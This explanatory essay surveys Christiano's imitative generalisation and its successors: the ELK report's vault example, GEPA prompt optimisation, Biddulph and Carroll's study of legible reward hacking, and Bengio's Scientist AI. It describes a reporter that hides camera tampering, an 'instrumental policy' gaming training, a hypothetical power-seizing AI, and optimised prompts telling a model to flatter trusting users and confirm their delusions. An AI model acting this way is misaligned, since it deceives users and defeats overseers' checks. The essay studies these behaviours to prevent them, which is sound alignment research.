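A method must perform well to attract users, but Christiano also treats performance as a condition of safety. If the safe method lags far behind an opaque one, people will end up using the opaque one to make decisions. In a December 2021 interview with Filan, he imagined a world in which machines do nearly all the important thinking. Someone who came to distrust the machines would have no comparably efficient alternative, and getting everyone to hold back together might be a very hard coordination problem.

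Christiano said that some other researchers are less worried about this because they think safe systems could be a little slower or less intelligent. People don't want to destroy the world, these researchers argue, and would be willing to wait. That is plausible if the handicap is small, but few people would wait for a method that cost a thousand times as much, and nobody knows how large the scheme's handicap would be.

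The pressure would remain even if every developer agreed to use the scheme. Suppose a large team of assistants answers the questions in D*, and one assistant has to forecast the level of a river. Z gives her some rough rules, but she would get a better forecast by training an opaque network on old records. If she does, her answer depends on that network's inductive bias, which the process is meant to exclude. Christiano told jon_crescent that even an idealised team of this kind must be competitive to stay aligned under such internal pressure. The search for Z faces the same pressure, as the instruction to copy a big network showed. Engineers can forbid opaque methods, but anyone who obeys the rule will get worse answers.

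In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) made the requirement more precise by comparing a safe method with an *unaligned benchmark*, meaning the architecture, training objective and optimisation method that developers would use if they ignored safety. The safe method should need only a little more computation to train, run in similar time, and do about as well on the original task. Ideally, the extra computation should also grow more slowly than the benchmark's. For example, if it were the square root of the benchmark's computation, it would add 1 per cent at 10,000 units and only 0.01 per cent at 100 million.

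### What makes the search expensive

When Christiano proposed the scheme in 2020, he expected three difficulties with the optimisation:

- Finding Z may be much harder than fitting a network to D.
- The imitator f has to predict what people would say given whichever Z it receives. This may be much harder than learning one fixed function from questions to answers.
- Z and f have to improve together. f trains on the current Z while the search keeps changing Z, and the search uses f's scores to decide what to change next.

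A rough calculation with invented figures illustrates why the method takes more computation than ordinary training. Suppose each question in D is 100 words long and Z is 5,000 words long. An ordinary network processes 100 words per example, while f processes 5,100. Gradient descent also adjusts all of the ordinary network's parameters at every step, whereas a search over text has to try an edit and check whether the score rises. To save time, the search might test each edit on 10,000 random examples. If the edit concerns something that comes up in one example in a million, there is a 99 per cent chance that none of the 10,000 involves it, in which case the test gives no evidence about whether the edit was right.

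Christiano's remedies, described earlier, were a network that learns to propose candidates as people do, a short code that the search can adjust using gradients, and an f that is accurate only near the current Z. He thought such an f might not be much harder to train than an ordinary network. He also suggested studying the optimisation separately by assuming at first that people can report a perfectly reasonable prior. He regarded all this as machine learning research that others could do.

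He was more concerned that even a perfect search would produce only the answers a person with some notes could give, which he called a central philosophical issue. To address this, he proposed replacing the notes with a library, but he acknowledged that this might make the optimisation even harder.

### Knowledge that resists words

Christiano explained to Filan that amplification needs a separate search for background knowledge because splitting a question into smaller ones can't reveal a fact like the height of the Eiffel Tower. Someone has to go and look, or read a report by someone who did. Gradient descent builds many such facts into a network, but a team that only splits questions would never learn them. He described Z as a big reference manual that would help the team predict, for instance, the next word of a web page.

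A fact like the height of a tower is easy to put in a manual, but an image classifier may also have learned that a certain kind of curve is often part of a book. Christiano said he could describe this in words, but the description would be far longer than what the network stores, and harder to search for. He expected skills to cause more trouble than facts. In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, Barnes had the same worry about dog breeds, which people recognise largely without thinking.

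Accuracy can depend heavily on cues that nobody would bother to write down. Suppose 1,000 independent details of a photograph each indicate whether a dog is a husky or a malamute, and each is right 52.5 per cent of the time. A labeller who goes with the majority, and tosses a coin if there is a tie, will be right about 94 per cent of the time.

| Details used | Right answers |
|---|---|
| 10 | 56% |
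| 100 | 69% |
| 1,000 | 94% |

A guidebook could list all 1,000 details, since each can be put into words. But a labeller who read the list would need hours for each photograph, and people editing the guidebook one line at a time would hardly notice that any single line helped. If we count only knowledge that people can both state and use, the scheme in this example gets perhaps 56 or 69 per cent, while the opaque network gets 94.

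Other knowledge can be written down but is useless in that form. Christiano's example was a network that simulates atoms using a billion numbers that describe how they move. Searching for a manual with a billion numbers in it is much harder than adjusting a billion parameters. Even with the manual, a person could predict where the atoms would be but not where the people made of them would be. Christiano concluded that the scheme is "completely screwed" if the manual has to be text.

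His verdict concerns matching everything a network can learn. He also told Filan that he believed more than most people do in the power of fast thinking that people can follow. In a field where experts already argue from stated reasons, such as contract law, a text manual might lose little accuracy. AlphaFold is probably at the other extreme, since little of what it has learned about proteins is likely to be easy to put into words. Losing accuracy there would be a pity, but the greater danger is that Z may lack the knowledge people need to see that an opaque system's plan is harmful.

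### A vault with a camera

Christiano and colleagues built their report around this danger. Their example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with sensors and machinery. An AI system runs it by predicting what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then choosing a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Many sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor must in some sense know about the picture, or it could not have predicted the video. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report what it knows in such cases.

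To analyse this, they suppose that both the predictor and the people reason with *Bayes nets*. A Bayes net is a diagram in which each node stands for a variable, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. Each node has a probability for each of its values, given the values of its parents (the nodes with arrows pointing to it). Multiplying these gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

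P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ).

Take a net with three yes-or-no nodes: whether the diamond is in the room, whether there is a picture in front of the camera, and whether the video shows a diamond. A guard gives the diamond a 0.99 probability of being there. If it is gone, she thinks there is a 0.5 probability that the thief left a picture, and if it is there, she rules a picture out. The video shows a diamond in either case. When she sees a diamond on the video, the probability that the real one is missing is

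(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.99 + 0.01 × 0.5) ≈ 0.005.

The guard is therefore 99.5 per cent sure that all is well. The predictor's net is much larger and includes the vault's machinery. Given the chosen actions, it might assign a 98 per cent probability that a picture will have replaced the diamond. It predicts the same video as the guard would, but for a different reason.

The engineers add a *reporter*, an extra part of the model that answers questions in words, and train it on cases where people are sure what happened. Two kinds of reporter do equally well on those cases. The *direct translator* reads the answer from the predictor's own nodes and reports that the diamond is probably missing. The *human simulator* works out what the guard would conclude from the predicted video and reports that the diamond is almost certainly there. The human simulator closely resembles the policy that Christiano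 had labelled BAD.

The report then proceeds as a game. A "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a possible situation, however unlikely, in which that training would produce the human simulator. The counterexamples therefore show that a strategy isn't guaranteed to work, not that it would fail in practice. Christiano and colleagues accept that real networks are messier than Bayes nets, but they think any solution will probably have to handle this simple case too.

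### When gradient descent outruns science

One of the builder's strategies is to improve the people who label the data. These people can change their own Bayes nets by reading, arguing and running experiments, which Christiano and colleagues call "doing science". AI assistants could speed this up, and the report assumes for the sake of argument that debate, amplification or a similar method makes them honest. People would then understand more kinds of tampering, and could correctly label cases that would have fooled them before.

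The breaker replies that gradient descent may be more efficient than science. Gradient descent changes a predictor in whatever way improves its predictions, while people change their minds in ways they understand, so there is no reason to expect both to acquire the same knowledge with the same amount of computation. The report compares a more powerful future AlphaFold with a model that can explain why a protein folds as it does, and considers it very plausible that the second model would take significantly more computation to train.

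Suppose the predictor takes 100 units of computation, the developers allow 10 more for safety, and explaining everything the predictor knows would take 5,000. The assistants use up the 10 units long before people learn everything the predictor knows. A reporter that reasons with the best net people could reach within that limit answers every training question correctly, as far as anyone can tell. But if the vault's AI tampers with the camera using a fact about transistors that is missing from people's net, the reporter doesn't mention the tampering.

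In a footnote, the authors concede that a builder might defeat this counterexample by showing that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can. They call this plausible but don't measure how much more work explanation takes.

### Adopting the best Bayes net

The builder's answer is for people to use gradient descent themselves. The report presents imitative generalization as a speculative way to do this, in three parts:

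1. Consider the space of changes that people could make to their Bayes net.
2. Learn a function that takes a proposed change and gives the predictions people would make, with AI assistants, after adopting it.
3. Search for the change that allows people to make the best predictions.

A footnote adds a penalty for changes that people find unlikely. The proposed change corresponds to Z, the function to f, and the penalty to Prior(Z). People adopt the best-scoring change, operate the vault with their new understanding, and answer questions about the resulting videos. Their answers become the reporter's training data.

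This strategy would overcome the breaker's last objection, because the search uses as much compute as ordinary training and looks for the best network that can be found with it, whether or not science would have found that network. The paper also mentions a form of debate that might achieve the same thing, in which the debaters propose whole models and people test them against the training data. A single move in the debate would then be about as large as the debater's own set of parameters.

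The new counterexample is *ontology mismatch*. An ontology here is the set of things a model uses to describe the world. The builder hopes that the search will add something useful to people's nets, such as a better account of transistors, and leave the nodes for "diamond" and "robber" as they were. But Christiano and colleagues point out that, in the worst case, the most accurate net might have no such nodes. People who adopted it could predict the video perfectly and still be unable to say whether the diamond was in the room. It would be as bad if the "diamond" node stayed but came to mean something else, and worse if nobody noticed.

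People would presumably find a net without diamonds or robbers implausible, which would earn it a penalty. But the penalty is fixed, so a small advantage on each of a billion examples outweighs it, as happens with an alien Z.

The dog-breed example doesn't show this problem because its D contains the labels people want to know. A guidebook without the concept of a husky could not lead anyone to answer "husky", so it would fit D badly. In the vault example, D consists of videos, but the important questions are about the diamond. A net can fit the videos perfectly without containing anything that a person would recognise as a diamond.

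Some kinds of mismatch are harder to repair than others. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, a reporter can search those points for the diamond. The authors thought such simple mismatches were unlikely. They could also imagine a model that forecasts society from principles about how ideas spread, without representing any individual's beliefs. They were most worried about models whose reasoning doesn't divide into anything people would call concepts. As evidence, they noted that they could recognise some of the computations in large language models but not many others, though the unrecognised ones might still turn out to be familiar concepts that nobody had identified yet.

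Christiano and colleagues thought the search could be useful, because people can inspect the best net once they have it, and that may be much easier than discovering it. They imagine aliens who simulate our universe and give us the code, along with a video of ourselves walking around in it. Working out the rules by ordinary science might have taken tens of thousands of years, but matching the code to everyday life might take only a few, because the right match would "click into place". The researchers still wanted a procedure for recognising the right match in any net, however strange. Without one, training a reporter in the ordinary way may again produce a human simulator, but one that simulates a better-informed human.

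They therefore turned from better training data to penalties on the reporter. One option was to penalise complexity, since simulating a person's whole way of thinking seems to take a longer description than translating a few concepts. But with a large enough predictor, translation could become the more complicated of the two. A penalty on computation fared somewhat better because the direct translator can reuse the predictor's reasoning, though the authors could still describe cases where simulating a person would be quicker.

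Imitative generalization kept a place in their larger plan as the search for knowledge, which another method would then have to make intelligible. In a deliberately silly example, the cheapest way to train a very capable AI is to reward it for baking delicious cakes, and the resulting AI, Cakey, eventually seizes power to make people praise its cakes forever. To avoid this, engineers would search for instructions that let people with AI assistants bake cakes as good as Cakey's. The best instructions might amount to running a physics simulation that nobody understands. A solution to ELK would then connect the simulation to things people care about, such as whether anyone is still alive.

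### Is cost really the objection?

*Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA*, a post from August 2022, questioned how much the report had shown against debate and iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). Its author had expected a fundamental flaw and found only that the methods might need a lot of computation. The post argued that the extra computation hardly matters to someone guarding a diamond. In its comic dialogue, a man who bought the cheapest vault has lost his diamond, while his friends, who paid five times as much for a vault based on debate, presumably still have theirs.

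The author added that a well-designed system would give its reporter enough computing power. Alternatively, engineers could use debate instead of an opaque planner to choose the vault's actions.

This is a fair criticism of the vault as an illustration, and the critic suspected that the report was meant to be about the world outside it. The report does give such a reason, which is the fear that if opaque planning turned out to be very effective, somebody would use it despite the risks. The aim was to remove the economic incentive to do so. The argument is therefore much weaker if explanation costs five times as much than if it costs a million times as much, and the report doesn't estimate the cost.

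The post doesn't discuss imitative generalization, but the objection to it also depends partly on cost. With an unlimited budget, people could keep doing science until they understood everything the predictor knew, so they would not need to adopt a net whose nodes meant nothing to them.

### From excitement to even odds

In July 2020, Christiano was very excited about learning the prior. He thought it might solve the problem of inaccessible information, which he considered one of the largest conceptual obstacles left for amplification and debate. He had expected both to need a larger reworking, and he now knew of no candidate obstruction to either. But he warned that the idea might fail for fundamental philosophical reasons, and that his post came nowhere near making a convincing case that it was feasible.

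By the following year he expected Z to look much like a network's weights, and he wondered whether the scheme only restated the original problem. The ELK report describes how his focus shifted. He first feared that gradient descent would produce a capable agent with its own aims, and imitative generalization was an attempt to learn what such an agent knows without creating the agent. The mismatch between ontologies then became the most obvious difficulty, since people who had the agent's model of the world might still be unable to tell whether its plans were dangerous.

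In December 2021 he told Filan that he still hoped to use gradient descent to find only the reference manual. The manual would have to be smaller than a scheming agent with the same knowledge built in, and he said it was very unclear whether this was possible. He thought the approach would quite likely also need adversarial training or formal verification of the network's behaviour.

The probabilities he gave that month are for broader goals than imitative generalization. In the report, he gave perhaps a 50 per cent chance that ELK is solvable in the worst case, and a 25 per cent chance of major progress within a year. He told Filan there were about even odds that researchers could find a good algorithm for doing something like deep learning without it killing everyone. The report describes imitative generalization as even more speculative than debate and amplification, and more likely to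 run into important difficulties.

The Alignment Research Center later offered prizes for algorithms that would solve ELK. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, including 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. It then published work on the *presumption of independence*, which means treating two things as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. It described formalising this presumption as central to its approach to ELK. Irving had needed something similar when he tried to estimate the probability that a set of statements about huskies and tomatoes were all true.

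## What has been built or proposed since that learns through readable hypotheses?

Nobody appears to have published a test of the full scheme. In June 2026, a reader of Biddulph and Carroll's *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (2026) noticed "big similarities" to imitative generalisation and knew of no empirical work on the scheme itself. A full test would need a readable Z, a prior from human judgement, a measure of how well Z fits D, networks that imitate people who rely on Z, and a D* that differs from D. Researchers have built systems with some of these parts, mostly for other purposes.

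### English hypotheses with a human prior

The closest match is a model of how people learn a concept from a few examples. Kevin Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, built it in four steps:

1. A language model reads the examples and proposes up to about 100 hypotheses, each a short description in English.
2. A second language model translates each description into a small computer program, which determines which cases it covers.
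3. Bayes's rule gives each hypothesis a weight.
4. The probability that a new case belongs to the concept is the share of the total weight held by hypotheses that cover it.

In one test, the Number Game, people see a few numbers from 1 to 100 that belong to a hidden concept and rate how likely other numbers are to belong. When told only that 16 belongs, they give 64 about a 50 per cent chance. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they are almost certain that the other powers of two belong.

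Ellis's model assumes that the examples are random members of the concept, apart from occasional errors. The range contains seven powers of two and 50 even numbers, so (ignoring errors) the four examples have a probability of (1/7)^4 under "powers of two" and (1/50)^4 under "even numbers". They are therefore about 2,600 times more probable under "powers of two". But the hypothesis "the numbers 2, 8, 16 and 64" gives them a probability of (1/4)^4, which is 9.4 times higher again, so only a prior can rule it out.

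Ellis took that prior from people without asking anyone how plausible a description was. Earlier experiments had recorded which new cases people thought belonged to a concept after seeing certain examples. Ellis adjusted the prior until the model gave similar answers, by maximising

Σ [r log p + (1 − r) log(1 − p)],

where r is the share of people who said that a new case belonged (or their average rating, scaled to lie between 0 and 1) and p is the model's probability that it did. The prior itself is simple. A ready-made network turns each description into 384 numbers that summarise its meaning, and the fitting finds a weight for each number.

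This could help with Barnes's problem that people can't say whether a guidebook's prior is 0.01 or 0.001, because they may reveal their priors more accurately by generalising from examples than by rating hypotheses. But people can generalise only from data they can take in, and the scheme is meant for a D that they can't take in. Engineers would have to fit the prior on small problems and then trust it on large ones, which is another distribution shift.

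With 50 to 100 hypotheses, Ellis's model closely matched the average ratings of eight people on the Number Game. A harder test used records of 1,596 people learning 112 concepts, such as "the largest shape in the group", by guessing which shapes belonged and then seeing the answers. The model explained 81 per cent of the variation in their responses, and its accuracy was within 3 per cent of theirs. GPT-4 alone did worse on both measures. Fitting the prior was critical here, because the unfitted prior, taken from a language model, depended more on the wording of a description than on its meaning.

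Ellis also tested 16 new participants on two concepts from outside the original set, "shapes with the majority colour" and "shapes with the least common colour". The model, with its prior fitted to the old data, correctly predicted that people would learn the first after two rounds of examples. It predicted four rounds for the second, but people needed three. This is limited evidence that a fitted human prior can work on hypotheses it wasn't fitted to.

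A human prior also brings in human mistakes. When the concept was "the largest shape, and it is also blue", both the participants and the model seem to have learned "the largest blue shape". Ellis could make the model slightly better than people at the task by fitting it for accuracy, but it then predicted their judgements less well. Christiano's scheme would face the same choice between accuracy and matching human judgement wherever people's priors are poor.

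Ellis's model has a readable Z, a human prior and a fit to data, and it keeps a weighted set of hypotheses rather than only the best one. It uses programs to apply each hypothesis instead of imitating how people would apply it. This works for descriptions of numbers and coloured shapes, which have exact meanings, but not for "large, fluffy dog". Ellis excluded concepts tied to perception, giving "dog" as an example. The descriptions are a line long, the examples number in the dozens, and Ellis thought it unclear whether the method could scale to complex systems of rules.

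### Learning by rewriting the instructions

Other researchers wanted to improve performance rather than model human thought. *Prompt optimisation* improves a language model's results by rewriting its *prompt*, the instructions it receives before a task. The network's parameters stay the same, so whatever the method learns has to appear as text.

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced a method that several later papers use. It needs a set of training tasks and a way to score the answers:

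1. The model attempts a few tasks with one of the current prompts. The system records its reasoning, its scores and any written feedback, such as an error message from a program that failed to run.
2. A language model reads the record, works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
3. If the new prompt does better on the same few tasks, the system tests it on a larger set and adds it to the pool.
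4. The cycle repeats until the budget runs out. The system then returns the prompt with the best average score on the larger set.

In step 1, the search may start from any prompt that is the best on at least one task. Agrawal and colleagues found that a search always starting from the best prompt overall tended to get stuck. Across four sets of tasks, that search raised the average score by 6.1 points, compared with 12.4 for their method.

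The results are often rules a person might write for a colleague. For example, one prompt for finding documents included the rule that if the first document gives the population of a small parish and the question concerns the wider region, the model should search for the region next.

They compared the method with *reinforcement learning*, which adjusts the network's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Both methods started from Qwen3 8B, a small open model.

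| Task | Original model | Reinforcement learning | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| Following detailed instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| Checking claims against documents | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| Getting help without revealing private data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Other mathematics | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
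| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GEPA beat reinforcement learning on five of the six tasks, using between 1,839 and 7,051 attempts per task compared with 24,000 for reinforcement learning. On the sixth, AIME 2025, it lost by about two of the 30 problems.

This is better than Christiano's doubts about text would suggest, but the conditions favoured text. The model could already read documents and do algebra, so the prompt mostly had to describe what the task required. The data were also scarce, and an experiment with a few thousand attempts can't test Christiano's worry about what a network learns from billions of examples.

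In terms of Christiano's formula, GEPA searches for the Z, here a prompt, with the best fit and leaves out Prior(Z). People have no say in which prompt is chosen. The f that applies the prompt is a language model that answers in its own way rather than imitating a person.

Two further experiments by Agrawal and colleagues help show whether that matters. In the first, they gave GPT-4.1 Mini the prompts that the search had written for Qwen3 8B. Its average score rose from 53.0 to 62.0, about three quarters of the gain from prompts written for GPT-4.1 Mini itself. Most of what the search learned must therefore have been in the text's meaning, or at least in something that affects two unrelated models in similar ways.

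In the second, they reversed the search to find additions that would lower a model's score without contradicting the task. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 76 to 10 per cent when the instructions included remarks that honey never spoils, that the Nile is very long and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. Most of its responses ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer. A person would have ignored the trivia. Someone judging the text for plausibility would have found three true statements and a sensible request, and could not have predicted their effect on the model. Christiano's scheme trains f on human answers partly for this reason.

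### Where the text fell short

Some of what these searches learn is about the grader, not the subject. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 85.2 to 90.8 per cent. Part of the improvement came from instructions to write answers in the form the benchmark expects, such as exact values instead of decimals. That is harmless here, but it is the same kind of knowledge as knowing that a contractor mixes up malamutes and huskies. The result comes from a single optimisation run, so it is unclear how much it would vary between runs.

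GEPA's search can also fail badly. *Reflection in the Dark* (2026) reports that, starting from a defective prompt, GEPA lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems from 23.8 to 13.5 per cent. The paper's alternative system writes down labelled hypotheses about what is wrong and tests several at once before rewriting the prompt. It reached 87.6 per cent from the same starting prompt. The paper also criticizes GEPA's search as a black box, even though its output is text, because nothing records why each change was made.

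*When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) tests GEPA on noughts and crosses. GEPA made Qwen3 8B a clearly stronger player, but the model then played nearly the same game each time. Against one opponent, 200 games followed 96 different courses before optimisation and only six afterwards. The model still fell well short of one of the reference players, and the researchers concluded that closing the gap would require changing its parameters. But a person can play noughts and crosses perfectly from a short list of rules, so the necessary knowledge can be put into words. Either the search didn't find such a list, or it found one that the model couldn't follow but a person probably could have.

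*Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) compared ways of combining prompt optimisation, which changes text, with reinforcement learning, which changes a network's parameters, on a hard set of claims to check. Optimising the prompt first and then applying reinforcement learning did no better than reinforcement learning alone, even with a much larger budget for the prompt. Alternating between the two did better, reaching an accuracy of 21.2 per cent. Replacing the resulting network's prompt with one optimised for the original model lowered its accuracy to 17.9 per cent, because the network and its own prompt had adapted to each other during training.

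Alternating improves performance but reduces legibility. If a prompt works fully only with the network trained alongside it, part of its effect depends on parameters that nobody can read. Steiner worried about this co-adaptation between Z and f, although nothing here indicates that the prompt contained hidden information.

Length is also a problem, since somebody has to judge the text. *GEPA* reports prompts up to 9.2 times shorter than those of another method, which adds worked examples to its prompts. *PrefPO* (2026) found that existing methods could produce prompts 14.7 times as long as the originals, or with 34 per cent repetitive content. Its own method, based on pairwise preferences, reduced these problems by a factor of three to five and matched or beat the leading methods on six of nine reasoning tasks. So keeping prompts tidy may not hurt performance much, at least for prompts of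 ordinary size.

### Prompts that admit to cheating

Biddulph and Carroll used GEPA to find out what a training process teaches. Reinforcement learning sometimes produces *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing what its designers wanted. The strategy is then somewhere in the model's parameters. Engineers can look for signs of it in the model's written reasoning, but the model may not write down a choice it can make in an instant. If GEPA can change only the prompt, the strategy should have to appear there.

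They built three sets of tasks, each with a deliberate flaw in the scoring:

- **Exam questions with hints.** Half of the multiple-choice questions contain a hint that points to a wrong answer. The scoring rewards the model for following the hint where there is one and answering correctly otherwise.
- **Flattery for the trusting.** Simulated users ask about mistaken or speculative ideas. The scoring rewards agreement if records of past conversations show that the user follows AI advice uncritically, but not if the user is sceptical.
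- **Word chains.** The model links words through familiar phrases (rock, roll, dice) and then criticises its own chain. A language model grades the result after reading the criticism, so admitting a weak link can cost points.

In all three, most of the optimised prompts that caused frequent hacking described the hack in plain English. Models that had learned to hack at similar rates through reinforcement learning mentioned it less consistently in their written reasoning. The flattery prompt was especially explicit. It told the model to look through the user's history, debunk the suspicions of users who consulted doctors or lawyers, and confirm the suspicions of users who acted on advice without checking it. Models trained by reinforcement learning did the same but very rarely mentioned that they were sorting users by how trusting they were.

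Biddulph and Carroll chose tasks that a model can cheat on without writing out its reasoning, so the comparison favoured prompts. Still, it tests the case where reading a model's reasoning is least useful.

A language model then deleted the instructions that described cheating and kept the rest. Hacking became less frequent. The score on the flawed measure fell, as expected, while the score on what the designers wanted generally rose. This result comes closest to demonstrating the central bet in Christiano's scheme. The data rewarded a bad rule, people could see the rule because it was written down, and removing it improved the model's behaviour where the data were misleading.

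There were cases where the prompts didn't reveal the hack:

- If the model already cheated without any instruction, the search had nothing to add. In an early version of the word-chain task, the model often wrote no criticism of its chain in the first place, so the prompt didn't have to tell it to hold back. The researchers solved this by having the task ask more firmly for criticism.
- Examples of cheating inside a prompt can induce it without any explanation.
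- Harmless-looking remnants sometimes survived the deletion. An instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID" tended to make the model confirm users' delusions. Where a hint took the form of a fake grading script, telling the model that it was "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made it copy the script's answer more often.

On two of the three sets of tasks, no prompt scored as high as reinforcement learning. Giving the search for prompts examples from a model already trained by reinforcement learning narrowed the gap, even without that model's reasoning. Biddulph and Carroll suggested that some strategies may be inherently hard to express in language, a concern Christiano and Barnes had raised about Z.

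Biddulph and Carroll's work fits a readable Z to data. Here Z is a prompt. A reader has pointed out the similarity to imitative generalisation, but the main difference is when the text is judged. Christiano's score includes Prior(Z), so the search itself avoids implausible candidates. Biddulph and Carroll have the prompt judged only after the search is over, as in microscope AI. Their judge is a language model, although they think a person could easily check one prompt per run.

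Another reader saw an advantage in this order, because the search does not reward prompts for evading inspection. If the score had included a penalty for prompts that look like cheating, "Confirm whatever trusting users believe" would have lost points, while "use jargon such as Quantum and RFID" would have kept them and had some of the same effect. The remnants appeared without such a penalty, and a search with one would probably find more of them. The judge in Christiano's version would therefore have to work out a text's effects as well as its claims.

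### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues' 2025 proposal, *Scientist AI*, is closer in ambition to Christiano's. One model generates theories that explain the data, a second uses those theories to answer questions, and the system keeps a posterior over many theories. In March 2024, a commenter on an earlier version of the proposal linked to *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*.

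Bengio gave his reasons in a talk, *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*. Like Christiano, he starts from the fact that many theories fit the same data. In some cases even unlimited data would not show which theory is right, because telling them apart would require an experiment nobody can do, such as changing the sun. Ordinary training settles on one theory, so the model can be confidently wrong.

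His example is a robot in front of two doors. Two theories fit everything it has seen, and they are equally probable:

| | Left door | Right door |
|---|---|---|
| First theory | People die | Cake |
| Second theory | Cake | Nothing happens |

A robot that picked one theory at random would choose the second theory half the time and go left. People would die if the first theory were true, so the total risk of deaths is 25 per cent. A robot that considered both theories would go right.

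The system would average the predictions of all theories, weighted by their posteriors, as a Bayesian would with the three husky entries. Before an AI system acts, the same calculation would give the probability that the action will cause harm, and the system would refuse if that probability were above a set threshold. Bengio hopes such a system would become safer with more computing power, since it would estimate the average more accurately. A system that searches for ways to maximise a reward would instead become better at finding flaws in the reward.

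Bengio's proposal differs from Christiano's scheme first in its prior. Bengio asks only that a theory's prior be easy to compute, whereas Prior(Z) is slow human judgement that a network has to imitate. An easily computed prior saves a lot of labour, and adding a persuasive preface to a theory can't raise it. But if the prior is based on a theory's length in some formal language, for example, people's sense of what is plausible affects it only through the choice of language.

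The second is legibility. In the talk, a theory contains general statements about the world and an explanation of every observation, so it is the same sort of object as Z. But Bengio's safety argument depends on averaging over theories, not on people reading them. A theory of protein folding that no person could follow would be acceptable if the second model could calculate with it. So nobody would have to put everything a network like AlphaFold has learned into words, a task Christiano thought hopeless.

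This moves the difficulty to connecting the theories to harm, because the system can calculate the probability of harm only if each theory implies something about harm in a sense people would recognise. Ontology mismatch is therefore a problem here too. Averaging over a million theories that have no concept of a diamond gives no probability that the diamond is missing from the vault. In Christiano's scheme, people at least have to use Z to answer the question, so they would notice that Z didn't help.

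The other serious objection is that nobody can compute the average, because there are astronomically many theories. Bengio calls both finding the probable ones and summing over them intractable. Standard sampling methods move through the theories in small random steps and can stay near one good theory for a very long time without reaching another. Bengio's group's answer is to train a network to use the good theories found so far to predict where others might be, as someone who has seen three corners of a rectangle can guess the fourth.

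That network has an inductive bias like any other. Suppose the threshold for harm is 1 per cent, and theories that predict a disaster hold 5 per cent of the true posterior. If the network finds theories that hold 90 per cent of the posterior but misses all those that predict a disaster, it estimates the risk as zero and the action goes ahead. Cohen and colleagues' learner would stop and ask a person if even one sufficiently probable hypothesis disagreed with the others. This is more cautious than averaging, but it also can't account for a hypothesis that nobody has proposed.

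Bengio doubted that theories alone would be enough. He expected people would eventually have to defend themselves against hostile AI systems, which would probably require an AI that acts on its own. The theories would then be used to check that AI's actions, but the check would leave out any theory the search had missed.

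## Is the method still needed for networks trained on human text?

Ellis's model and the prompt searches all depend on a language model that can already propose ideas a person would find sensible. It learned to do this in *pretraining*, the long first stage, before training on particular tasks, in which developers train a network to predict an enormous amount of human writing. This suggests an objection to Christiano's whole proposal. He wanted Z because a network's inductive bias leads it to different conclusions than people would reach, but a network trained on human writing may already extrapolate much as people do.

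Pretraining could help with the huskies in two ways. A billion captioned photographs probably include huskies on lawns and beaches, so a network pretrained on them would already be familiar with dogs like those in D*. The network also probably responds to fur and muzzles already, and tying the label "husky" to those may take a smaller adjustment than building a rule about snow. If this holds in general, engineers could train the network on questions whose answers people can check and rely on its answers to the rest, without a guidebook or a search.

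### Christiano's grid

Christiano examined this plan in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021) and called it the *naive training strategy*. He imagined an AI system that learns to make money and also to answer questions about the world. Engineers pick questions that people can answer reliably and train the system on those answers. If it buys a stock because it has inferred that the executives of two companies have spent the last month in merger talks, it should mention the talks when asked. The hope is that honest answering is a natural policy for a network to learn. The alternative is the policy he had earlier labelled BAD and now called the *instrumental policy*, which answers well only where good answers improve its training score. Predictable mistakes in the human answers would favour this policy, because it would reproduce them.

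From seven years of conversations with machine learning researchers, Christiano had the impression that many of those optimistic about alignment expected sufficiently capable models to generalise honestly. Many alignment researchers dismissed the project altogether. He disagreed with them mainly about method, because he wanted to find the simplest case where it fails before calling the problem hard. He still believed that something like amplification and imitative generalisation was necessary. But he had come to think that imitative generalisation would itself sometimes need a network to translate a model's knowledge into human language, which would bring back many of the naive strategy's difficulties.

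*Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* proposes a test using a model that predicts both English and French text but has seen no large set of translations. The model must have learned something about the tone of French sentences, because tone helps predict the next word. Researchers would train it to answer questions in English about French grammar and the meanings of French words, then ask it whether a French writer sounds angry or sad. Bilingual speakers can grade the answers about tone, although the training used none of their judgements about it.

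Christiano wanted only three to five categories of question because he thought the real problem had about that many. People answer some questions quickly and others only with careful thought. On a third kind, careful people make mistakes that a very thorough analysis can catch, and on a fourth, they never get the right answer. The system has to generalise from the first three categories to the fourth, however many examples each contains.

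He guessed that the plain version of the test would fail, but thought it more likely to work if trainers also rewarded answers about tone for being plausible. Someone who knows no French can still see that "en colère means 'angry'" doesn't answer the question of whether the author is angry. Rewarding plausibility would leave only models that tell the truth and models that give plausible answers without regard to truth. Since the training also forces the model to be truthful about grammar and definitions, being truthful about everything might be the easiest thing to learn. A commenter on *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* worried that the extra training might mask the problem, because it would make answers plausible but only somewhat more correct.

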